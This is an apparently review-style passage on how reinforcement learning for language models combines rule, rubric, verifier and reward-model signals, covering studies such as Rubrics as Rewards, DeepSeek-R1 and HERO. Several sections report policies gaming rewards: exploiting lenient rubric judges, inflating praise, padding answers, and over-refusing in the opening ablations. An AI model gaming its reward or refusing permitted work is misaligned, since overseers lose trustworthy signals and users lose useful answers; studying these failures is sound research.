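The ablations used a smaller policy. Removing the reward model's score on safety prompts slightly increased over-refusal, and so did skipping the supervised training on ideal responses. Adding the rules to a reward model that already favoured refusals cut over-refusal by 16%.

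The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand, spaced evenly from +1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content. The F1 score was 93.1, compared with 94.1 for fitted weights, but only 2.9% of hard refusals had the ideal style, compared with 76.7% for fitted weights. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raised the share with the ideal style to 67.5%. Fitting the weights therefore did little to improve the balance between safety and over-refusal, and it improved style mostly by making the rule term large enough relative to the reward model's score.

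### A checklist for every prompt

Rules about refusals apply to many prompts, but the requirements for a good medical answer depend on the question. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers took up prompt-specific rubrics in late 2024 and 2025 as a nearly verifiable reward for questions that have no checkable answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, usually working from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each. A judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that it earns:

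$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, Important ones 0.7 and Optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which a response meets by avoiding a mistake, have a weight of 0.9.

One of their prompts is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The two Essential criteria are applying the dosing formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. Three Important criteria cover the reason for correcting only partially, the steps of the calculation and the patient's data. The rubric also has one Optional criterion and a Pitfall about the danger of overcorrection, and the weights of all seven criteria add up to 5.3. A response that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A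 response that gives only the formula and the right dose scores 0.38.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, so the judge determines how much a wrong dose lowers the score. This version did best overall in a comparison that included judges with no rubric. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

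| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A judge with a rubric does clearly better than an unaided one, but a reference answer alone gives nearly two thirds of the gain. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than judging with a reference answer, although the difference is 0.3 points. HealthBench also scores responses against rubrics, which may favour policies trained on them. The relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is better evidence that training with rubrics helps on other kinds of test. Rubrics helped small judge models most.

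The weights seem to have mattered little. Removing the category labels gave 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics. Removing the Pitfalls made no difference, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because predicting the mistakes a policy will make is hard for a language model.

### When one failure cancels the rest

A veto sets a response's whole score to 0 if it fails one critical check, however well it does on the others. With a veto on the dose, the wrong bicarbonate answer scores 0 and the terse correct one still scores 0.38.

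Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used a veto against reward hacking. They examined responses with suspiciously high rewards in early training runs and wrote a defence rubric for the patterns they found. Any response that contains praise of the user's question or of the response itself scores zero. They report that this made longer training runs possible. Their framework also includes terms for criteria that interact, and it reduces the reward for further gains on a criterion that a response already meets well, which is called saturation.

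Rubicon-preview, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with more than 10,000 rubrics and about 5,000 examples, gained an average of 5.2 points on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following. The paper reports that the model kept its reasoning ability, and its average on five reasoning tests barely changed. But its score fell from 63.0 to 60.4 on GPQA-Diamond and from 63.8 to 59.4 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, while its results on competition mathematics improved.

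Rubrics for different tasks also conflicted. Training only on creative and empathetic tasks lowered scores on two instruction-following tests by about 6 points each, and training only on instruction following lowered an emotional-intelligence score by 2.2. Huang and colleagues therefore trained on instruction following first and on creative tasks afterwards, but Rubicon-preview still lost 1.9 points on IFEval, one of the two instruction-following tests. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested the model separately and also found losses on IFEval, alongside gains in open-ended conversation. To address this, it combines a rubric for each prompt with programs that check strict requirements, such as a word limit.

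### Errors by the judge

A policy can exploit a rubric by getting the judge to credit criteria it has not met, or by meeting every criterion at the expense of something the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then checked the same responses against the same rubrics.

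Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. In 36% of cases, the judge credited a criterion with several requirements when the response met only some of them, and in 35% it credited something the response had only implied. The rest were loose matches, such as a response on the right topic that did not make the required claim.

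A stronger judge is the obvious remedy, but it costs more. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when to stop training without a panel of frontier models. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric requires without being prompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. However, because the measure is based on the rubric, it can't detect what the rubric omits.

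### Omissions in the rubric

This second problem occurred even with the strong judge. In medicine, the frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they compared responses using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's score rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

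Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' weighting is a cause. Criteria that reward a response for containing something held 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content held 8.6%. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should mention. Their evidence is correlational, from one training run per setting, and they did not test whether adding more penalties would help.

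*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a different explanation, that adding up the criteria causes the problem. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and measured rubric coverage and appropriateness, scored on physicians' criteria that were not used in training. When the reward was a weighted sum of the criteria, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

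The researchers found this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Cutting the trained model's answers by 42% did not restore appropriateness, which suggests that length was not the main cause. The researchers also grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that a response earned credit only for meeting every criterion in a group. This recovered a third of the loss, which supports the incentive explanation but leaves most of the loss unexplained.

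The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives each group a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. Within a group, the value of meeting one criterion depends on the others. In a group of three, if the policy meets each of two criteria half the time, independently, then meeting the third earns the group's full weight only a quarter of the time. The policy so has little reason to collect isolated easy points. Rewards from different groups are still added together. If the formula and the dose form a group in the bicarbonate example, the wrong answer's score drops from 0.81 to 0.62, which is still higher than the score of the terse correct answer.

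ProRubric raised coverage to 35.0 and appropriateness to 36.8, well above the weighted sum but far below the untrained model's 54.1. Having the judge score the original list as a whole, much as Gunjal and colleagues had done, recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness, about as much as ProRubric did. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers from the same collection of rubrics brought appropriateness above the untrained model's level and roughly matched ProRubric on HealthBench (35.1 against 34.7), but it lowered the score on a medical exam by 5.7 points. The experiments show a better way to use rubrics in reinforcement learning, but they don't show that reinforcement learning was the best use of the rubrics here.

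The harm also depends on the task. In writing, two judges without a rubric overwhelmingly preferred the policy trained on a weighted sum. Rubrics also don't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained on expert-written criteria for following complex instructions raised its average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795, while its responses became 33% shorter. Those scores may be slightly too high because they come from the 81 prompts used to choose the best version of the model.

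### Repairing and updating rubrics

Several other remedies change the rubric itself. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, found that rubrics revised by people were generally stricter than those written by models, which suggests that human revision mainly corrects criteria that are too lenient or too vague. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning starts.

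A rubric that is sound at the start can become easier to exploit as the policy changes. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps some criteria fixed and revises the rest during training, for example by tightening a criterion for wit after the policy has exploited it with sarcasm. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) addresses policies that learn the preferences of one judge. It leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step, so the rubric keeps changing. This makes exploiting any one criterion less reliable, but it cannot supply a criterion that was missing from the start.

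A criterion can also stop contributing to training, because it cancels out of the GRPO advantage when every response in a group meets it or none does. *RuACT* (2026) found that 60.9% of its observations of a criterion on a prompt were inactive in this way. When responses written with the criterion in view outscore all the ordinary ones, the method trains the policy to imitate them. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) weights criteria by how well they distinguish good responses from bad ones, instead of by fixed points. The approach comes from the statistics of exams, where some questions separate strong from weak candidates better than others. The model assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which is doubtful when a rubric combines, say, medical accuracy with tone.

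### Rubrics alongside a verifier

A verifier can check the final answer while a rubric covers the reasoning or presentation. *V-Rubrics* (2026) tested this combination on questions about images. Rewarding only the final answer gave an average score of 66.25, and adding a rubric reward raised it to 67.74. Another version standardised the reward components separately and applied them to specific parts of the response. It reached 68.04, but because both changes were made at once, it is unclear which one helped. Rewarding only the answer worked better on parts of two benchmarks, and the rubric helped most where partial credit for reasoning was useful.

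Developers can also assign the two rewards to different prompts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which using a verifier for closed-form problems and rubrics for open-ended questions beat using either signal alone. This result supports training on both kinds of task, but it gives little evidence about adding two rewards for the same response.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) adds a program's score to a judge's score. It trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an AI agent's actions. The judge scores each prediction on five qualities, for a total between 5 and 25, and for some of the data the program also gives 0 or 25 for correctness. The judge's score has nine times the weight of the program's. If they are averaged with those weights, failing the program's check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, and losing one mark on a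 single quality lowers it by 0.9. The developers credit the program with reducing reward hacking, but at that ratio three extra marks from the judge can make up for a failed check.

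## Rewards introduced in stages: DeepSeek-R1 and its successors

A program's check and a learned score can apply to different responses, or at different points in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly on problems that a program could check, and added reward models for helpfulness and safety only near the end. Guo, Yang and colleagues described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), released in January. The version published in *Nature* in September has a long supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

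Before R1, DeepSeek already divided its rewards by type of question. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the company's previous chat model, rules score the maths and programming problems that have checkable answers. A reward model scores the rest, including free-form answers that it compares with a reference. R1 kept this division but introduced the rewards in stages.

### Accuracy and format alone

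DeepSeek first trained a separate model, R1-Zero, starting from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and skipping the usual fine-tuning on example answers. The reward was

$$R_{\text{rule}}=R_{\text{accuracy}}+R_{\text{format}}$$

with equal weights. The accuracy reward comes from a verifier, and the format reward checks for tags around the reasoning. Maths answers also have to stand in a fixed place, such as a box, for the checker to find them, so the accuracy reward enforces some formatting of its own.

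Guo and colleagues left out reward models at this point because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining a reward model to keep up with the policy would also have taken a lot of computation.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.001), and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy. In the idealised exponential formula, each replacement applies the reward's factor again, so k replacements have the same effect as dividing β by k. The penalty therefore slowed the policy's movement but did not limit how far it could eventually go.

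R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It also did poorly on general requests, with a win rate of 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares pairs of responses.

### The four stages of R1

For R1 itself, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of readable worked solutions. It then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with the rule-based rewards and a new reward for keeping to one language.

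The policy from that stage wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems. The researchers kept only the correct ones and discarded reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. They then went back to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 of the remaining solutions and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning.

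The second fine-tuning started again from the pretrained model, so the first round of reinforcement learning influenced R1 only through the solutions it had produced. The filter on those solutions was also stricter than a combined reward. It removed even correct solutions if they mixed two languages, whereas in a combined reward a high accuracy score can make up for a low language score.

| Reward | Part of the response it reads | Prompts | When DeepSeek used it |
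|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Final answer or code | Maths, code, science, logic | Both rounds of reinforcement learning |
| Format | Tags around the reasoning | All | Both rounds |
| Language consistency | Reasoning | All | Both rounds |
| Helpfulness model | Final summary | General | Last 400 steps |
| Safety model | Reasoning and summary | General, safety set | Last 400 steps |

The final summary, which follows the reasoning, is the part the user reads as the answer. Guo and colleagues applied the helpfulness model only to this summary to reduce interference with the reasoning. They applied the safety model to the whole response because the reasoning can also contain harmful content.

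The separation is only partial, because GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so a summary with a high score also makes the reasoning before it more probable. The arrangement does prevent a policy from raising its helpfulness score by making the reasoning look good.

### A reward for keeping to one language

The language reward is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language:

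$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

DeepSeek added the language reward directly to the other rewards. Its influence depends on the group of rollouts, so it can matter even though it never exceeds 1 and a correct answer earns a full point. The following example uses invented language scores for four rollouts and leaves out the format reward, which is the same for all of them.

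| Rollout | Language score | Total if only A and B are correct | Advantage | Total if all are correct | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.09 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 1.9 | −1.00 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.90 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.09 | 1.9 | −1.00 |

When only A and B are correct, losing a tenth of the language score lowers the advantage by about 0.2. When all four answers are correct, the same loss lowers it by 2, because only the language score varies and GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The same happens when no answer is correct. The language reward therefore has most of its effect on problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy, where accuracy gives no signal.

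Guo and colleagues tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that also tended to mix languages, training it with and without the reward. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward but gradually declined without it. Maths performance was comparable either way, and performance on a coding benchmark was slightly worse with the reward. They accepted this loss because people prefer text in one language and find it easier to read.

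The ablation is one of the few in this literature that remove a single reward and keep the rest. However, the researchers plot the loss in coding performance without giving a number. They measured the share of words in the right language, so their claim about readability assumes that readers care about this. The result also comes from a model about a hundredth of R1's size. In R1, the worked solutions and the filter also favored the right language, so the reward itself may have contributed less.

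All the training questions were in Chinese or English, and R1 may still reason and reply in English when a user writes in another language.

### One reward for each kind of prompt

For the last stage, Guo and colleagues write the reward for a batch of data as

$$R=R_{\text{reasoning}}+R_{\text{general}}+R_{\text{language}}$$

where R_reasoning is the rule-based reward and R_general is a reward model's score plus the format reward. This looks like a weighted sum with equal weights, but the terms mostly apply to different prompts. Reasoning prompts get the rule-based reward. Each general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness set or a safety set and gets only that set's reward model. For a single response y to prompt x, the formula amounts to

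$$r(x,y)=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{language}}+\begin{cases}R_{\text{accuracy}} & \text{if } x \text{ is a reasoning prompt}\\ R_{\text{helpful}} & \text{if } x \text{ is in the helpfulness set}\\ R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if } x \text{ is in the safety set}\end{cases}$$

The format and language rewards are therefore added together for the same response, while the prompt determines whether accuracy, helpfulness or safety is rewarded. This strongly affects how the rewards interact. Suppose four replies to a general prompt score 3.2, 3.6, 4.0 and 4.4 for helpfulness and are equal on format and language. Their GRPO advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and would be the same if the reward model's scores were ten times as large. If DeepSeek had instead added helpfulness to accuracy on a maths response, a wrong answer with 4.4 for helpfulness would total 4.4, more than the 4.2 for a correct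 answer with 3.2 for helpfulness.

When developers mix rewards by prompt, they set the balance mainly through the number of prompts of each kind, and they don't have to calibrate a reward model against a verifier. But the policy still has only one set of parameters, so an update that improves its replies to general prompts can make the programs it writes worse. This conflict no longer shows up as advantages with opposite signs on one rollout.

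Mixing by prompt also leaves some combinations unrewarded. No maths solution is rewarded for being both correct and helpfully explained, so any improvement in R1's explanations of maths has to carry over from other prompts. On a safety prompt, a curt refusal and a considerate one can both count as safe, and the helpfulness model scores neither. *Llama 2* has the same gap on its tagged prompts.

### Why the preference rewards came last

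Only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage included general prompts and preference rewards. According to the *Nature* supplement, the general data consisted of 66,000 questions for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness. If the researchers kept the earlier batch size of 32 questions, those 400 steps covered at most 12,800 prompts, or about a sixth of the general data.

Guo and colleagues used the preference reward only briefly because they found that more steps with it could lead to reward hacking. They show a run of about 700 steps in which the helpfulness score rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, declined. The graph's scale runs from 0.28 to 0.36, so the decline was at most eight percentage points.

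The researchers trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times in random order, and the researchers averaged the verdicts and dropped pairs without a clear winner. They also kept the preferred and rejected responses at comparable lengths across the dataset. They trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

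Reward hacking is only one possible explanation for the decline in the graph. The helpfulness model was supposed to measure how useful replies to general requests are, which Codeforces doesn't measure. A policy could become more helpful and still get worse at programming because the updates for general prompts disturbed what it had learned before. That would be one reward displacing another, by the distinction in the opening section. To show that the policy was exploiting the reward model, the researchers would have needed human judgements of the replies to general prompts at several points in the run. They might also have repeated the run with more programming problems in the batch, which should have reduced the decline if the cause was displacement.

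The experiment also provides evidence about how long to use the preference rewards, but little about when to introduce them. Introducing them late kept the policy's exposure to them short, but using them only for the first 400 steps of the stage would have kept it equally short. Putting them last is reasonable because later training on reasoning problems could erode what the policy had learned from them, and Wang and colleagues describe the final stage as polishing a model that can already reason. DeepSeek has not published a comparison of the two orders.

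### What each stage changed

Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage. R1-Zero was a separate run, and its column is included for comparison.

| Test | R1-Zero | After first fine-tuning | After reasoning RL | After second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese maths olympiad | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
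| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval, instruction following | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard, general requests | 53.6% | 77.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the AIME score by 15 points and the AlpacaEval score by less than 6, but lowered the ArenaHard score. The final stage added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard, but only 1.7 on AIME. This fits the view that the two kinds of reward improve different abilities, and that a developer who wants both abilities needs to use both kinds of reward.

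The final column covers all 1,700 steps, and the policy trained only on reasoning problems for the first 1,300, so the column does not isolate the effect of the preference rewards. The programming rating rose by 283 points over the whole stage, but it may have risen further by step 1,300 and then fallen. A test at that step would have shown whether the preference rewards lowered it. The researchers also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 for this stage because higher values led to incoherent text.

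The ArenaHard gain also deserves less weight, because DeepSeek-V3 used ArenaHard's prompt format when it labelled the preference pairs for the helpfulness model, so the policy trained on something close to the test's own criteria. AlpacaEval's larger gain is better evidence, although a language model judges that test too. In January 2025, R1 tied for first place in human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, after a correction for style, but there are no such votes for the earlier stages.

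R1-Zero still scores higher than the final R1 model on CNMO and GPQA-Diamond. The gap was already there after the first fine-tuning, before R1 had received any reward, so it isn't good evidence that readability or the extra rewards weakened R1's reasoning. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker reasoning at that point to the small number of worked solutions in the fine-tuning data. The two models also had different amounts of training, so comparing them can't show whether combining rewards worked less well than rewarding accuracy alone.

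### From stages to a single mixture, and away from it

Other laboratories quickly adopted the recipe. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alibaba mirrored it for its larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi for MiMo 7B. Kimi k1.5, from the same period, used a weighted sum of rewards. DeepSeek has since changed the recipe twice, in the models described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

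| Model | Rewards for reasoning problems | Rewards for general prompts | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Accuracy, format, language | Helpfulness or safety model, format, language | Preference rewards in the last 400 steps |
| V3.2 | Rule-based outcome, length penalty, language | A judge with a rubric for each prompt | Everything in one stage |
| V4 | Rules or test cases, with a length penalty for each reasoning mode | A judge with rubrics | Separate specialists, then distillation into one model |

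V3.2's developers merged reasoning, alignment and agent tasks into one stage of reinforcement learning because, they say, models trained in several stages tend to forget what they learned in the earlier ones. They report that the merged stage balances performance across domains. Guo and colleagues had limited preference rewards to 400 steps, whereas V3.2's mixed training lasted for thousands. By then, the reward for general prompts had changed from a single learned score to a rubric written for each prompt, which may be harder to exploit. If so, the longer training doesn't contradict the earlier finding.

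*DeepSeek-V3.2* also changes the balance between rewards by computing the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. The four helpfulness scores from the earlier example then give advantages of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and multiplying the scores by ten multiplies the advantages by ten. Mixing by prompt therefore no longer protects against differences in scale, and a judge with a wide range of scores can dominate the update even though it never scores a maths problem. The change also removes the exaggerated effect of the language reward in groups where every answer is correct, because a tenth of the language score now counts the same there as in any other group.

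The developers also found that domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and that maths can do better with a weak penalty or none. A developer who mixes rewards by prompt can easily set the penalty for each domain, since each prompt belongs to one domain.

For V4, DeepSeek replaced the mixed stage with specialist models and on-policy distillation. It says the new method avoids the loss of performance often seen in mixed reinforcement learning. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that a mixed stage balances the domains well. Both may be true for different models and amounts of training, but DeepSeek gives no measurements with either claim.

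V4 also drops conventional reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy scores responses itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. The developers describe the scores as highly robust and say that the method needs few human annotations. Mahmoud and colleagues, however, found that policies learned to exploit errors in rubric judges, which is a reason to doubt that the scores are so robust. Self-judging could make this worse, because if the policy misunderstands a subject, the error would affect both the answer and the score. Scoring the same responses with an independent judge during training would show whether this happens.

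Laboratories' technical reports rarely isolate the effect of a reward mixture. Between R1 and V4, DeepSeek changed the pretrained model, the data, the amount of training and the algorithm along with the rewards, so the later models' better results don't show that their reward mixtures were better. V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant of V3.2, comes closer to a controlled comparison. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data, with a reduced length penalty, and reports that it matched Gemini 3.0 Pro, then one of the strongest closed models, on reasoning. But DeepSeek also added the data and reward method from an earlier project on mathematical proofs, so the improvement could come from the longer reasoning, the narrower training or the proofs. Separating these effects would take a training run for each change.

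## A reward model kept within a verifier's verdict: HERO

DeepSeek-R1 used its accuracy reward and its reward models on different prompts, so a high helpfulness score could not make up for a wrong answer to a maths problem. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, instead applies a verifier and a reward model to the same response. The method is called HERO, for Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization. The verifier checks whether a maths answer is right, and the reward model ranks the responses that received the same verdict.

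### What maths verifiers miss

Maths verifiers can reject correct answers because the same answer can often be written in many ways. Tao and colleagues compared several checkers on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems. Half have answers in complicated formats that verifiers tend to wrongly reject, and the other half are problems that an 8-billion-parameter model almost never solves. Three language models answered each problem, giving 750 responses.

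| Checker | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted (false positives) | Accepted answers that are right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict verifier in verl | 53.6% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 97.5% |
| Newer verifier in verl | 83.7% | 68.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Math-Verify library | 67.6% | 38.6% | 1.6% | 96.1% |
| Language model trained as a verifier | 70.9% | 49.5% | 6.3% | 89.3% |
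| Reward model, threshold 1 | 73.2% | 91.7% | 46.4% | 67.7% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 75.6% | 84.2% | 33.5% | 72.7% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 71.9% | 62.4% | 18.1% | 78.5% |

The strict verifier in verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, rejected the correct answer f(x) = 2x because of how the model had formatted it. Math-Verify rejected a correct list of ten integers that a model had split between two boxes.

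The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, scores maths solutions. With a threshold of 1, it accepted nearly all the right answers but also almost half the wrong ones. None of its thresholds matched the overall accuracy of verl's newer verifier, and at a threshold of 7 it did worse on every measure. These figures are a good reason to use the verifier to determine which answers are correct.

HERO adds a reward model because it might distinguish between responses with the same verdict. Tao and colleagues looked at the groups of rollouts from one training step and measured how often the reward model scored a response the verifier had accepted above one the verifier had rejected. The median across groups was 92% and the mean 79%, though in 13.7% of groups the figure was between 40% and 60%, close to chance. This is encouraging, but it tests a distinction that HERO leaves to the verifier, and does not show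 that the reward model can tell a better wrong answer from a worse one.

### Separate ranges for right and wrong answers

Let v be the verifier's 0-or-1 verdict on a response and s its reward-model score. HERO first rescales s among the responses in the group that have the same verdict, then places the result in a range that depends on the verdict:

$$u=\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}+\epsilon},\qquad \hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if } v=0\\ 1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if } v=1\end{cases}$$

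Here s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores among the responses with that verdict, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On problems with easily checked answers, the researchers set both α and β to 0.05, so wrong answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one if α + β is less than 1. HERO uses the learned score for both right and wrong answers, whereas gating would ignore it for wrong ones.

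HERO also gives each prompt a weight, on the theory that the policy has more to learn from prompts where the reward model's scores vary widely:

$$w=w_{\min}+\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(\sigma-\bar\sigma)}}$$

σ is the standard deviation of the reward-model scores in the group and σ̄ is its running mean over training. The final reward is w · r̂. The main text of *Hybrid Reinforcement* gives weights from 0.5 to 2 with k = 5, and its appendix gives 0.4 to 3 with k = 6.

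### A mixed group and an all-wrong group

The following example has five rollouts with invented reward-model scores. The verifier accepts rollouts A and B in the first case and rejects all five in the second. The advantages follow the usual GRPO formula.

| Rollout | Reward-model score | Advantage from that score alone | HERO reward, A and B right | Advantage | HERO reward, all wrong | Advantage |
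|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 0.033 | 0.88 |
| B | 2 | −0.88 | 0.95 | 1.12 | −0.033 | −0.88 |
| C | 7 | 1.32 | 0.05 | −0.71 | 0.050 | 1.32 |
| D | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.81 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| E | 1 | −1.32 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −0.050 | −1.32 |

In the mixed group, HERO works as intended. The reward model gives C the highest score, but C is wrong, and training makes it less likely. With the verifier alone, A and B would each have an advantage of 1.22 and the others −0.82, so the reward model changes the advantages only slightly.

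In the all-wrong group, the verifier alone would give every rollout an advantage of zero. HERO's rewards differ by at most 0.1, but GRPO divides them by their standard deviation, which is 0.038. The advantages are exactly those the reward model would give on its own. This happens whenever all the verdicts in a group agree, because r̂ is then a constant plus a multiple of s. GRPO removes both the constant and the multiplier when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so changing α from 0.05 to 0.5 would not change this group's advantages.

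The prompt weight also cancels, because scaling every reward in a group by the same factor leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. With the scores in the table, σ is 2.28. If the running mean were 2, the main text's settings would give a weight of 1.70, which would not change the advantages. The weight cancels in mixed groups as well.

### Did the training divide by the standard deviation?

Tao and colleagues do not write out their advantage formula, even in the ICLR 2026 version, but they say they used GRPO in verl. The standard GRPO formula divides by the standard deviation, as Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows for single rewards and *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows for summed ones. verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists turning this division off as a change needed for a variant called DrGRPO. Tao and colleagues therefore probably divided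 by the standard deviation, unless they changed that setting.

If they did, the limit on the reward model holds only in mixed groups, and the prompt weight has almost no effect anywhere. It would cancel exactly without the small constant in GRPO's denominator. Yet Tao and colleagues report that the weight raised the average score on tests with easily checked answers from 60.8 to 62.0, and the score on HardVerify-Math from 69.4 to 73.2.

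One possible explanation is that they applied the weight after computing the advantages. They call it advantage reweighting in their heading, although their formula applies the weight to the reward. The difference could also be due to chance, since 3.8 points on a test of 250 problems is about ten answers, and the sampling error of a score near 70% is about 3 points.

They may also have turned the division off. The limit would then hold in every group, but the policy would learn little from groups with a uniform verdict. In the example, the largest advantage would be 0.05 in the all-wrong group and 0.65 in the mixed one. The researchers attribute much of HERO's success to what the policy learns from uniform groups, which would be harder to believe if those groups gave such a weak signal.

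### Training data and main results

The training problems came from OpenMathReasoning, a large collection of maths problems. Tao and colleagues had a model answer about 40,000 of them and ran the verifier on the answers. For the easy-to-verify set, they drew 2,000 problems at random from those where the answer passed. The hard-to-verify set had 2,000 problems where the answer failed, and a mixed set had 1,000 of each kind. An answer can fail because the verifier doesn't recognise its format or because it is wrong, so the hard-to-verify set probably contains many problems that are just hard to solve.

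The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, because training was often unstable when it started directly from the base model. They sampled eight rollouts per problem and used no KL penalty.

Four of the tests have easily checked answers. The other two are HardVerify-Math and about 750 questions from TextBookReasoning, chosen because the usual verifier had trouble with their answers. For these two, GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer.

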